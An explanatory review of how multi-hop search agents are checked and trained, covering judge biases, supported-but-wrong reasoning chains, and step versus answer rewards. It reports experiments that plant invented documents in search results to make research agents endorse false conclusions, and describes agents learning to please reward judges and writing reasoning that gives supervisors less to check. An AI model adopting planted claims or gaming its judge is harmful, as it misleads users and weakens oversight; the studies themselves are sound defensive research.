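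Rhetoric can also sway the judges of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they hadn't read. When one side used tactics such as jargon, padding or fallacies, verdicts shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the difference may come from the stories. A single step with a few quotes leaves less room for such tactics, which may be an advantage of Ought's format.

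### Believable conclusions

People also tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument that all roses are flowers because all flowers have petals and all roses have petals. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because things other than flowers could have petals too. In a chain of reasoning, it would be a true but unsupported step.

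*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a classic 1983 experiment. When the conclusion was believable, people accepted 92% of valid arguments and 92% of invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. The paper also reanalyses 22 other studies with 993 participants. It finds that belief generally didn't change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, although the 1983 results suggest that people stop checking the logic once they like the conclusion. People were more willing to accept both kinds of argument when the conclusion was believable, though the pattern varied with reasoning ability.

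That distinction affects how strongly a pass indicates that a step is valid. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of valid steps and 25% of invalid ones when the conclusions are hard to believe. Under the standard statistical model of such judgments, a judge with the same ability to discriminate might accept 95% of valid steps and 56% of invalid ones when the conclusions are easy to believe. A pass then multiplies the odds that a step is valid by about 3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. A stricter threshold for steps with believable conclusions would correct for this, but it would also reject more valid steps.

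Ought's judges had no strong opinions about the claims, so belief bias of this kind probably explains few of their errors. People who check an AI system's research will often have opinions. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans rate short political arguments. The participants preferred arguments that matched their own views. In an earlier version of the experiment, agreement with the conclusion affected ratings about 2.5 times as much as the quality of the argument. The participants were also fairly tolerant of contradictions. When an argument had a statement in the middle that went against its conclusion, they rated it below good arguments but above appeals to authority.

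Showing each judge only one step may reduce the bias, because most judges never see the final answer. A believable conclusion within the step can still sway them.

### From one text to several documents

All these experiments used one text per question or none, so applying their results to several documents takes some guesswork. Claims about the names, places and dates in many multi-hop questions should be easier to judge than claims about a critic's attitude, which depend on tone and irony. But REVEAL's annotators often disagreed about factual steps too.

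In Ought's best setting, judges accepted 42% of true claims with about four steps each. If steps are independent and equally hard, the judges passed a good step about 81% of the time and would pass only about 19% of sound eight-step chains.

Judges also miss more context when there are several documents. Someone can check whether a quote from a 5,000-character review is misleading by reading the whole review in a few minutes. With several documents, the sentence that changes a quote's meaning may be in a different document, or in one that the system never retrieved and that no opponent can quote. Michael and colleagues expected that getting key evidence out of a single adviser would become harder as the body of evidence grows. They were more hopeful about debate, because their judges decided after seeing only 3.5% of the story on average. Khan and colleagues, whose stories were about as long,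 left open whether debate would work on questions that draw on a whole scientific literature. Ought hoped to move on to collections of books. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the reader Wei Dai said he couldn't find any later report and that the results didn't seem very conclusive.

Judges in Ought's format would probably accept the Anna Berg chain. One judge confirms from Document A that Anna Berg designed the Halden Bridge, and another confirms from Document B that Anna Berg studied at Norvik University. A third judge, who sees these two subclaims without the documents and has to assume that both are true, estimates how likely it is that the bridge's designer studied at Norvik. The estimate will be high, because both subclaims use the same name and the judge has no reason to suspect that they refer to different women. The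 second expert can't object, because no sentence in the documents states that the designer and the student are different people. This problem rarely arises within a single film review, so Ought's results may understate how often judges miss a gap between documents.

A human judging a bridging step needs the passages from both documents, just as a model verifier does. The person writing the rebuttal also needs to be able to say, "Nothing in Document B connects this woman with the bridge." Both changes give the judge more to read, which makes it less attractive to show people one step at a time.

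## Failures that remain when every step is supported

Suppose a biography shows that the two Anna Bergs are the same woman. Every step of the chain now has support, but the answer can still be wrong. The system may establish 1911 and then submit 1921. It may look up the university where Berg taught instead of the one where she studied. Or the year in Document C may be a misprint that several websites have copied. Chu and colleagues have measured the first two kinds of failure, in which the answer doesn't follow from the chain or the chain doesn't address the question. Comparing the steps with the documents can't reveal the misprint, because the error is in the evidence.

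### Support, alignment and closure

Chu and colleagues score a response on three properties, each 1 or 0. Local soundness, L, is the support that earlier sections have discussed. If ℓₜ is 1 when step t is supported and 0 when it isn't, then

L = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ

where the product covers only steps that matter, meaning those that add a fact, an inference or a calculation. One unsupported step makes L zero, as under the weakest-link rule.

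Alignment, A, is 1 if the chain pursues what the question asked for, with the same entity, relation, conditions and type of answer. A chain that stops early can still be aligned. Closure, C, is 1 if the chain's claims, taken as true, establish the submitted answer. A fact that appears only in the documents can't fill a gap in the chain, and it isn't enough that the chain and the answer don't contradict each other. Global sufficiency is then

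G = A × C

A response is reliable if L and G are both 1. If L is 1 and G is 0, the response is in what the paper calls the local-global gap.

One benchmark question is whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. Qwen3-8B wrote that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck*, that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. The passages support every step and the chain addresses the question, so L and A are both 1. The model then submitted *Please Give*, so C is 0. More evidence wouldn't have helped, because the chain already contained everything needed to answer correctly.

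### How often supported chains fall short

After the screening described earlier, the study covered 866 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered every question with any extended reasoning mode turned off, which gave 2,598 responses. Two people labelled each response. They judged the steps and the alignment before they saw the submitted answer, and saw the reference answer last, so a correct answer couldn't make a bad step look better. Another annotator settled their disagreements, which occurred on almost a third of the responses.

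The models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly. Every step had support in 79.3% of responses, and 73.7% of all responses were also aligned and closed. Of the 313 responses that failed alignment or closure, 145 contained only supported steps. Even a perfect support checker would therefore have passed 145 inadequate responses along with 1,914 reliable ones, so about 7% of the responses it passed would have been inadequate.

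Of these 145 failures, 132 ended in a wrong answer, so an answer key would have caught them. But a key misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. The published counts imply that 200 of the 2,114 right answers (9.5%) had flawed reasoning, and in 172 of those cases the only flaw was lack of support. Outcome-only judging and support checks therefore miss largely different responses. Without an answer key, checks on alignment and closure have to catch some of the failures that the key would have caught.

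Chu and colleagues tested three support checkers, two of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested two judges that did not see the documents. The alignment judge saw only the question and the chain, and the closure judge also saw the answer. Each checker could flag at most 5% of the reliable responses, so flagging at random would catch about 5% of the bad ones.

| Failure, with an Anna Berg example | Cases | Best support checker | Alignment judge | Closure judge |
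|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: the chain finds the year of the university where she taught | 51 | 12% | 67% | 14% |
| Unfinished chain: it stops at Norvik University, and the answer is 1911 | 25 | 20% | 60% | 64% |
| Detached answer: the chain establishes 1911, and the answer is 1921 | 69 | 10% | 17% | 57% |
| All three | 145 | 11.0% | 42.1% | 42.8% |

The best support checker caught 40.8% of chains with an unsupported step, the failure it was built to find, so it was much weaker on the failures described here. Averaging probably explains part of this weakness. The two GPT-based checkers also read the submitted answer, but they score the share of claims that have support. In the *Moonstruck* case, one unsupported claim out of six would still give a score of 0.83, not far below the average of 0.92 for reliable responses on one of these checkers. A stricter checker could write the answer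 out as a last step ("*Please Give* has the director who was born first") and apply the weakest-link rule. This would probably catch many detached answers and wrong targets, but not an unfinished chain whose answer happens to be in the documents.

The alignment and closure judges work best together. The figures in the table imply that they would catch at least 89 of the 145 cases (61%), but they could also flag as many as 10% of the reliable responses (about 190). A flag from either judge is therefore a reason to recheck the answer rather than reject it.

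These failures may be rarer in stronger models. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same responses, the gap averaged 3.0% for Qwen3-32B and 6.6% for Qwen3-8B across the benchmarks. The study didn't test any of the leading models.

### Training the answer to follow the chain

Chu and colleagues also propose a training method, E-Closure, which uses altered copies of each question. In their example, a novel's author was born in Paris, France, and the question is which country the author was born in. In one copy, the document gives the birthplace as Berlin, Germany, so the first step that depends on the birthplace should change, and so should the answer. In another copy, the document is the same but the question is about the city, so the chain should change.

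The model trains on the right response to each version. It also has to prefer the right output over the output that belongs to the other version, by a set margin:

Δ = ℓ(right output | input) − ℓ(other output | input) ≥ 0.5

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives each token. The margin applies in both directions, so a model that always favours "France" fails when the document gives Berlin. Separate margins cover the links from evidence to step, from question to chain, and from chain to answer.

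The table shows percentages averaged over the three models and three benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning means training on good responses to the original questions.

| Training | Right answers | All steps supported | Reliable | Supported but insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.8 | 92.6 | 81.9 | 10.7 |
| E-Closure | 92.8 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 6.2 |

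Ordinary fine-tuning made the chains better supported but doubled the failures in which every step is supported, which support checkers tend to miss. On MuSiQue, about a quarter of responses then failed this way. E-Closure avoided most of that increase, although its rate is still slightly above that of the untrained models. Some of this difference arises because training made fully supported chains more common, and only those chains can fail this way. Among fully supported chains, the failure rate fell from about 7.2% without training to 6.5% with E-Closure.

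GPT-5.6 Sol built the training data and scored the results, though people audited samples of each. The method also teaches a model to follow its written chain when the chain conflicts with the documents. The answer then matches the chain more closely, but any error in the chain is also more likely to carry over into the answer.

### When the source is false

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often research agents repeat false claims from their sources. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and generated documents to support it. One set described a nonexistent setting in a chemistry program as the solution to the problem in the question and as already adopted by 92% of research groups.

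The team put these documents into the search results of two open-source agent systems, each running on three different models. Without them, no report endorsed the false conclusion, as expected for such specific inventions. With one false document, 54.7% of reports endorsed it, and with five, only 58.3%. In runs with up to three documents, the adoption rate was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Agents adopted the false conclusion more often when the documents were laid out as research papers (61%) than as social media posts (37.5%). The documents' rank in the search results made little difference.

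Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted 27% of the false conclusions when given one document and 54% when given three. The team had to supply the documents as local files, which may have made them look more trustworthy than web pages. Even so, the rate fell to 8% when the documents came from obscure institutions.

The models could recognise these documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access all classified it as misleading. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was one of the five, yet it endorsed 65% of the false conclusions when it ran inside one of the agent systems. Checking can therefore catch false documents, but the checker has to look beyond the source. When a second agent rechecked each claim in the finished report, adoption of the false conclusions fell from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. That agent searched the same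 contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and count them as confirmation.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests a harder case for step checks, in which the correct answer has to be pieced together from several documents while a single document states a wrong one. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer follows from a vendor directory, certificate records and delivery records, but no document states it. The test then adds one trade article that names a different supplier. On 100 such tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%.

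Step-level verification could make this worse. The false answer needs one source step, which the article fully supports. The right answer needs several source and bridging steps, and the verifier could wrongly flag any of them, so it is more likely to reject the right answer than the false one.

The remedy in this case is to trace the summary back to the records. When GPT-5.4 got all the records at once, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false article. When it had to search, a general instruction to verify its evidence raised its score from 12 to 28. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to between 64 and 67, but the experimenters wrote those instructions with this trap in mind.

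### When contrary documents are missing

A report can mislead even when all its sources are accurate. Suppose six of ten studies find that a treatment works and four find that it does harm. An agent that reads only three of the favourable studies can cite each one correctly and still give a reader the wrong impression of the evidence.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure this by giving each document a score Y between −1 (against) and 1 (for). The evidence in a fixed pool of N documents then points in the direction

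θ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

In the treatment example, with scores of exactly 1 and −1, θ is 0.2, but the three studies the agent read average 1.

The team ran a public research agent on 36 questions whose documents argue for or against a claim, ranking either the supporting or the opposing documents first. After the agent had read two documents, changing the order moved their average stance by 0.58. In 49% of runs, that average fell in a different category (for, against or neutral) from the whole pool. The order also changed what the agent searched for next. Each pair of runs started with the same query, but by the fourth search, 64% of pairs were using different ones.

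To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues predict the direction of every document in the pool, then adjust the prediction using the documents that the agent read, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to open. On the 36 questions, this cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.24, so nearly all the gain came from considering the whole pool.

The method needs a list of all the available documents and the probability that the agent would open each one. Nobody has either for the open web. Some documents may also be unreachable, for example behind a paywall. If a fifth of them are, reading all the rest only narrows θ to a range 0.4 wide. The average also doesn't measure truth, because by default it gives a large trial no more weight than a small one. A simpler check for ordinary use, which *Search Shapes Conclusions* didn't test, is to run a new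 search for evidence against the conclusion, with queries that don't come from the agent's earlier findings.

### When copies look like confirmation

Three websites that give 1911 as Norvik's founding year seem to confirm Document C, but they don't if they all copied it. Suppose each independent report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by k. After n reports,

odds after = odds before × kⁿ

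With k = 3 and a starting probability of 20%, one report raises the probability to 43% and three independent reports raise it to 87%. Three copies of one report should leave it at about 43%.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that model judges often don't make this distinction. They gave four judges 80 false claims about invented people, with and without reports from invented news outlets. Without reports, the judges accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted with reports.

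| Reports shown to the judge | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical reprints, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three identical reprints, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three reprints, with a note that they share one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three differently worded reports | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

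The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed a single report, so copies could hardly change its verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 wasn't statistically significant, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports differed in wording, which is easy to fake. It also overreacted to the note, rejecting every claim with one source, including true ones, although such a claim deserves as much belief as a single report. The judges had no way to tell true claims about invented people from false ones, so the experiment measures how they count evidence, not how well they detect lies. All four models are old by late-2026 standards.

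Copying is common in the news. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the real copies they examined were agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner.

Their remedy is to group the copies and show the judge only the earliest report from each group. They tested it by inserting claims into about 15,000 real articles. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 0.57 to 0.09, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Part of the first result is circular, because the program that grouped the copies had also been used to find them. A fairer test used articles that a language model had reworded. Comparing the text linked none of these to their originals, so they checked how many names, dates and figures in the later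 article were new. With this check, acceptance fell from 0.67 to 0.14, or to 0.34 if the rewriter also made up details.

The same test recognised only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add facts of their own. It also misses cases where two outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying each other. Counting sources without a judge is risky too, because a detector that misses 8% of copies has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of mistaking at least one of ten copies for a second source.

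Agreement between AI agents raises the same problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or through a judge who could see the original material. The paper warns that several explanations may depend on the same unverified connection between facts. For instance, if three agents all assumed that the two Anna Bergs are one woman, their agreement would add no evidence for step 3. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt another system's error more readily when they already find that wrong answer plausible, so agents built on the same model are poor checks on one another.

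*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) told models to assess the credibility of each source before choosing between conflicting answers, which reduced the effect of repetition in the OLMo models but didn't remove it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeated statements with no apparent source can sway a model as much as several distinct speakers. Removing the copies before the judge sees them is safer than asking the judge to discount them.

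### Which check each failure needs

The alignment and closure checks are the easiest to add, because the judge doesn't have to reread any documents. Detecting failures in the evidence requires information that neither the chain nor its cited passages contain.

| Failure | Extra check | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chain pursues the wrong target | Compare the chain's target with the question | Question and chain |
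| The chain doesn't establish the answer | Test whether the answer follows from the chain alone | Question, chain and answer |
| A source is false | Trace the claim to the original records, or find evidence gathered separately | Records or pages outside the agent's own collection |
| Contrary documents are missing | Search for evidence against the conclusion | The full pool of documents, or a new search with different queries |
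| Several sources are copies | Group the reports by origin and count each group once | Agency credits, owners and publication dates |

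## Training search agents on answers or on steps

Verdicts on answers and steps can also serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of search agents can score only the final answer or score the steps as well. Scoring mistakes matter more in training than in a single evaluation, because a model rewarded for unsupported steps will write more of them when it answers later questions.

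### One reward for a whole search

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, taught small open models from the Qwen2.5 family to search by rewarding only their final answers. The agent works in a loop:

1. The model writes some reasoning, followed by either a search query or an answer.
2. If it writes a query, a program pauses the model, fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text.
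3. The model continues from there, and the loop ends when it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Nobody shows the model how to search or rewards it for searching, but it searched more often as training went on. The version with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% exact match over seven test sets, compared with 30.4% for a model of the same size given the results of a single search. The training update has to skip the retrieved passages, which the model didn't write. When the team included them, the average fell to 34.3%.

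The difficulty is deciding which steps deserve the credit. In GRPO, one of the two training algorithms the team used, the model attempts each question several times. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every word the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose two of five attempts at the Anna Berg question end in 1911. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. If a right attempt includes step 3, which assumes that the two Anna Bergs are the same woman, training reinforces that assumption as strongly as the correct reading of Document A. An attempt that reads Document A correctly but later misreads a date loses credit for both steps. The other algorithm, PPO, learns to predict the reward from a partial attempt, so it can give different steps different credit. But it is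 still predicting only whether the final answer will be right.

### Step rewards from the final answer

A cheap way to score a step, borrowed from mathematics, is to see how often continuations from it reach the right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, use this method in a system called ReasonRAG. The value of a partial chain is

Q = (1/k) × Σ vᵢ × α^(steps in attempt i)

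where k is the number of continuations, vᵢ scores the final answer of each from 0 to 1, and α is at most 1, so that longer attempts earn less.

TreePS-RAG, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TREEPS-RAG*, grows a tree of attempts during training. The value V of a step is the share of right answers among the L attempts that branch from it. Its advantage compares V with the value of the whole tree and the value of the step before it:

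A = (2V − V(whole tree) − V(previous step)) / √L

Neither method needs labels for steps, but both can reward a wrong step that happens to lead to the expected answer. Suppose the agent has read Documents A and B and can either assume that the two Anna Bergs are the same woman or look for a biography of the designer. The answer key gives 1911.

```
Documents A and B read
├── Assume they are the same woman → 1911, 1911, 1911, 1911
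└── Search for a biography         → 1911, 1911, wrong year, no answer
```

| | Assume | Search for a biography |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Steps per attempt | 5 | 7 |
| ReasonRAG value, with α = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| TreePS-RAG value | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| TreePS-RAG advantage | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Both methods train the agent to assume rather than check. ReasonRAG's length penalty makes the gap relatively wider, because checking takes extra steps. If the designer had studied at a university founded in another year, the assumption would have scored zero and both methods would have discouraged it. Over many questions, training favours assuming whenever g, the share of unsound chains that reach the right answer, is higher than the success rate of checking. In the chains that Pham and colleagues labelled, g was about 50%. At that rate, training favours assuming unless checking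 succeeds on at least half of the questions.

GPT-4o explored the trees for about 4,600 questions, which gave 13,289 pairs of a better and a worse step. Zhang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the better step in each pair. In its own tests, ReasonRAG averaged 34.4% exact match, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1, which had trained on 90,000 questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own agent on final answers alone, it scored 21.3% with 5,000 questions and 32.0% with 10,000. However, the step-trained agent learned from text by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step rewards. The stronger teacher can't be the whole explanation, though, because imitating GPT-4o's preferred steps without the paired comparisons gave only 23.9%.

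The TreePS-RAG paper has a fairer comparison. With the same questions and settings, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 48.7% with tree rewards and 47.0% with answer rewards. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.0% and 47.7%. The paper also compares its results for an older 7-billion-parameter model with Search-R1's published scores, where the gap is more than nine points. Much of that gap may come from other differences in training.

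### Step rewards from known evidence

Some test sets list the documents needed for each question, so a program can reward an agent for finding them. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, the reward for each search is

r = (1/n) × Σ max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0) − (share of fetched documents already seen)

Here n is the number of needed documents, cᵢ is the similarity between needed document i and the closest document the search returned, and mᵢ is the highest similarity from earlier searches. The agent also receives rewards for its final answer and for queries that share words with reference queries.

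Suppose the agent needs Documents A, B and C, each search fetches three documents, and unrelated documents have a similarity of 0. A first search that finds A earns 1/3. A second search that finds B along with two documents the agent has already seen earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The team added the penalty for repeats because it had seen agents waste searches on repeated confirmation, which also made them hallucinate more. The penalty may also discourage useful double-checking.

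This reward covers retrieval but not the reasoning that follows. An agent that fetches all three documents gets full credit for finding them, whether or not it establishes that Anna Berg the designer and Anna Berg the student are the same person. The list of needed documents can also be wrong. If it includes a passage about the wrong Lorenzo Costa, the agent gets credit for finding that passage. StepSearch's training questions come from MuSiQue, which includes some questions without a complete path to the answer.

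Later methods measure the value of a search differently. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the context after a real search with randomised versions of it. *KnowGPO* (2026) uses a verifier to count how many new items from a list of required knowledge each search supplies. Both also reward the final answer.

### Step rewards from a judge

Unlike the other two kinds of reward, a judge can score what the agent concludes from the documents. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) began by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge agents trained on answers. On HotpotQA, 82% of Search-R1's queries followed sensibly from its reasoning, but only 56% of its reasoning passages made proper use of the documents it had just retrieved. The best agent they tested reached 59% on the second measure.

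They then trained an agent with a reward that included such verdicts, in a system called VERITAS. In its most accurate version, the reward was

R = exact match + 0.05 × (judge's score for use of the documents)

Calling a large model for every step would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to copy verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller model agreed with one author on 91 of 100 examples. Over seven test sets, the average share of reasoning that passed rose from 60.8% with Search-R1 to 69.7% with VERITAS, and exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The small judge apparently supplied both the reward and the final scores, so some of the nine-point rise could come from the agent learning what that judge accepts.

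Zhou and colleagues also found that the written reasoning can change greatly while accuracy stays about the same. They tested a version of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting. Its exact match was 43.6%, about the same as without the extra reward, but the share of reasoning that made proper use of the documents was only 36.3%. The reasoning just before the answer contained that answer 15% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary Search-R1. The agent often issued its next query without discussing the documents it had just retrieved, and kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. It may still have used the documents without writing about them, but a supervisor reading the reasoning would have had much less to check.

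*ProRAG* (Wang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) starts with the kind of tree that ReasonRAG uses. To address the problem with lucky steps, Wang, Zhao and Dou had GPT-4o compare alternative steps at the same point in the tree and pick the more logical one. They trained a step judge on these choices and added its scores to the reward for the final answer. People agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of 50 pairs.

### PRO-Step and right answers with flawed steps

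The most direct evidence on how these rewards affect flawed-but-correct answers comes from Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*. They built their training data in four stages:

1. An agent wrote 16 chains for each of 2,000 questions, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, labelled about 110,000 steps good or bad and gave its reasons. Its instructions told it not to rely on its own knowledge and to mark a step as bad if it added nothing useful.
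2. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the reasons and labels. This was the step judge.
3. For 5,000 questions, the agent explored a tree with up to three options at each point. Each step got the value V = Q + 0.3r, where Q is based mainly on the scores of the answers below it, with a discount for length, and r is 1 if the judge approved the step and 0 if not.
4. They paired better and worse steps from the same point in the tree, kept pairs with a clear difference in answer score, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting 15,877 pairs with DPO.

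The judge's approval added only 0.3 to a step's score because the team wanted it to decide between steps with similar answer scores without overriding large differences. In the Anna Berg tree, approval would raise the search for a biography from 0.24 to 0.54, still below the unsupported assumption's 0.59, although PRO-Step also passes credit back from later steps that the judge approves, which could change the order. A judge with this weight doesn't remove every lucky step. In the training pairs, the share of preferred examples that were flawed but successful fell from 19.8% to 10.7%.

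After training, Kim and colleagues gave each agent 500 questions from each of three multi-hop test sets. With the agents' identities hidden, QwQ-32B then checked the chains with right answers for flawed steps, excluding the final answer step. The exact match scores in the table come from a larger test on five sets, and the last column is calculated from the other published figures.

| Agent | Average exact match | Right answers, of 1,500 | Right answers with a flawed earlier step | Right answers with no such flaw |
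|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 34.5% | 474 | 26.8% | 347 |
| Same trees, pairs chosen by outcome alone | 32.7% | 447 | 40.3% | 267 |
| Search-R1 | 32.0% | 439 | 33.3% | 293 |
| StepSearch | 33.2% | 457 | 33.0% | 306 |
| ReasonRAG | 32.6% | 430 | 21.6% | 337 |

The first two rows are the controlled comparison, since they differ only in how the team chose the training pairs. Adding the step judge cut the rate of flawed chains by 13.5 percentage points while the number of right answers rose. With the judge, the rate was only 6.5 points lower than Search-R1's. StepSearch had almost the same rate as Search-R1, as one would expect if rewarding retrieval does little for the reasoning afterwards.

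ReasonRAG's result is harder to explain, because its reward comes entirely from final answers and yet it had the lowest rate of flawed chains. The difference from PRO-Step wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). ReasonRAG also got fewer answers right, but the two agents had almost the same number of right answers without a flagged flaw. ReasonRAG may have learned to write better steps from GPT-4o's text, or its preference for short chains may have left fewer steps in which to make a mistake. Lucky steps may also be too rare in its trees to do much harm.

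One of the paper's cases resembles the Anna Berg problem. The question concerned Vernon Sewell, but a baseline agent answered at its second step, using evidence about John Sewell. PRO-Step rejected that path, kept searching and answered correctly at the ninth step. This confusion was easier to spot than one between two women called Anna Berg, because the first names differed.

### How much the flaw rates prove

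The step judge learned from QwQ-32B's labels, and QwQ-32B also measured the flaws. PRO-Step may therefore have learned to write steps that QwQ-32B rates well, including some that another judge would reject. Random labelling errors would normally hide part of a real improvement, but a bias shared by the judge and the measure could show an improvement that isn't real.

Two audits tested the labels. The research team checked 50 chains and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample of 500 steps under the same instructions, with these results:

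| Kind of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The flaw rates leave out final answer steps, where agreement was best, and depend on search and reasoning steps, where it was moderate at best. The kappa of 0.12 for reasoning steps is imprecise because it comes from only 50 steps, but it gives little reason to trust those labels. Separate reasoning steps were rare in the training data (0.5%), since a search step usually includes the reasoning before the query. Bridging steps are therefore probably scattered among the search and answer steps, and the audit can't show how well QwQ-32B judged them.

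"Flawed" also has a broader meaning than "unsupported". QwQ-32B could mark a step as bad because the query was vague, the search found nothing relevant or the agent repeated itself. A chain that recovers from a failed first search could therefore count as flawed even if everything in it is supported, but a bad inference in the final answer step isn't counted. So the 26.8% doesn't estimate how many right answers rest on an unsupported step.

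The gains in accuracy don't depend on QwQ-32B's labels, but they are uneven. PRO-Step beat Search-R1 by 9.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, which accounts for about three quarters of the average gain. The differences on the other four sets were not statistically significant. PRO-Step was trained on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, while Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on other datasets. Scores also vary a lot with the set-up. The best version of Search-R1 in its own paper averaged 38.0% on the same five sets, higher than PRO-Step's 34.5%, but it used a different retriever.

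The best test would be for people, or a model unrelated to QwQ-32B, to relabel the two controlled agents' right answers, looking only for unsupported steps. Each agent gave about 450 right answers, so this would be manageable.

### When agents learn to please the judge

Rewarding an agent when a judge approves its work encourages the agent to find whatever the judge will approve, including work the judge approves by mistake. Over-optimisation occurs when the judge's scores keep rising but the quality they are supposed to measure stops improving or falls.

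The problem can appear without any training, when a program picks the best of many chains. Kim and colleagues had a model write up to 128 chains for each question and selected the one that a judge scored highest. With VersaPRM and a judge designed for mathematics, the answers got worse as the number of chains grew, often falling below a majority vote. These two judges often gave high scores to plausible chains with invented facts, because they checked the logic but not the documents. Even if a judge gives its top score to only 1% of bad chains, a pool of 128 bad chains has a 72% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁸) of containing at least one with that score. PRO-Step's own judge did better, with a top choice that was about as accurate as the majority vote on two datasets and almost five F1 points better on the third.

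Developers can limit the risk during training by giving the judge a small weight. The table shows average exact match at different weights, but the two systems' weights are on different scales.

| Weight on the judge | ProRAG | PRO-Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3 | 32.7 |
| 0.1 | 40.3 | not tested |
| 0.3 | 40.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.5 | 39.2 | 31.4 |
| 0.7 | 38.5 | not tested |
| 0.9 | 38.4 | not tested |
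| 1.0 | not tested | 33.4 |

As the judge's weight increases, ProRAG's scores rise and then fall back to where they started. Its developers think that with a heavy weight the agent learns the judge's errors. PRO-Step did worse with a weight of 0.5 than with no judge, but better with a weight of 1.0. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may be as large as the 1.8-point gain at the chosen weight. The paper's significance tests don't cover these differences because they compare results across questions, not across repeated runs. VERITAS's three repeat runs differed by only 0.4 points, but it used a different training method.

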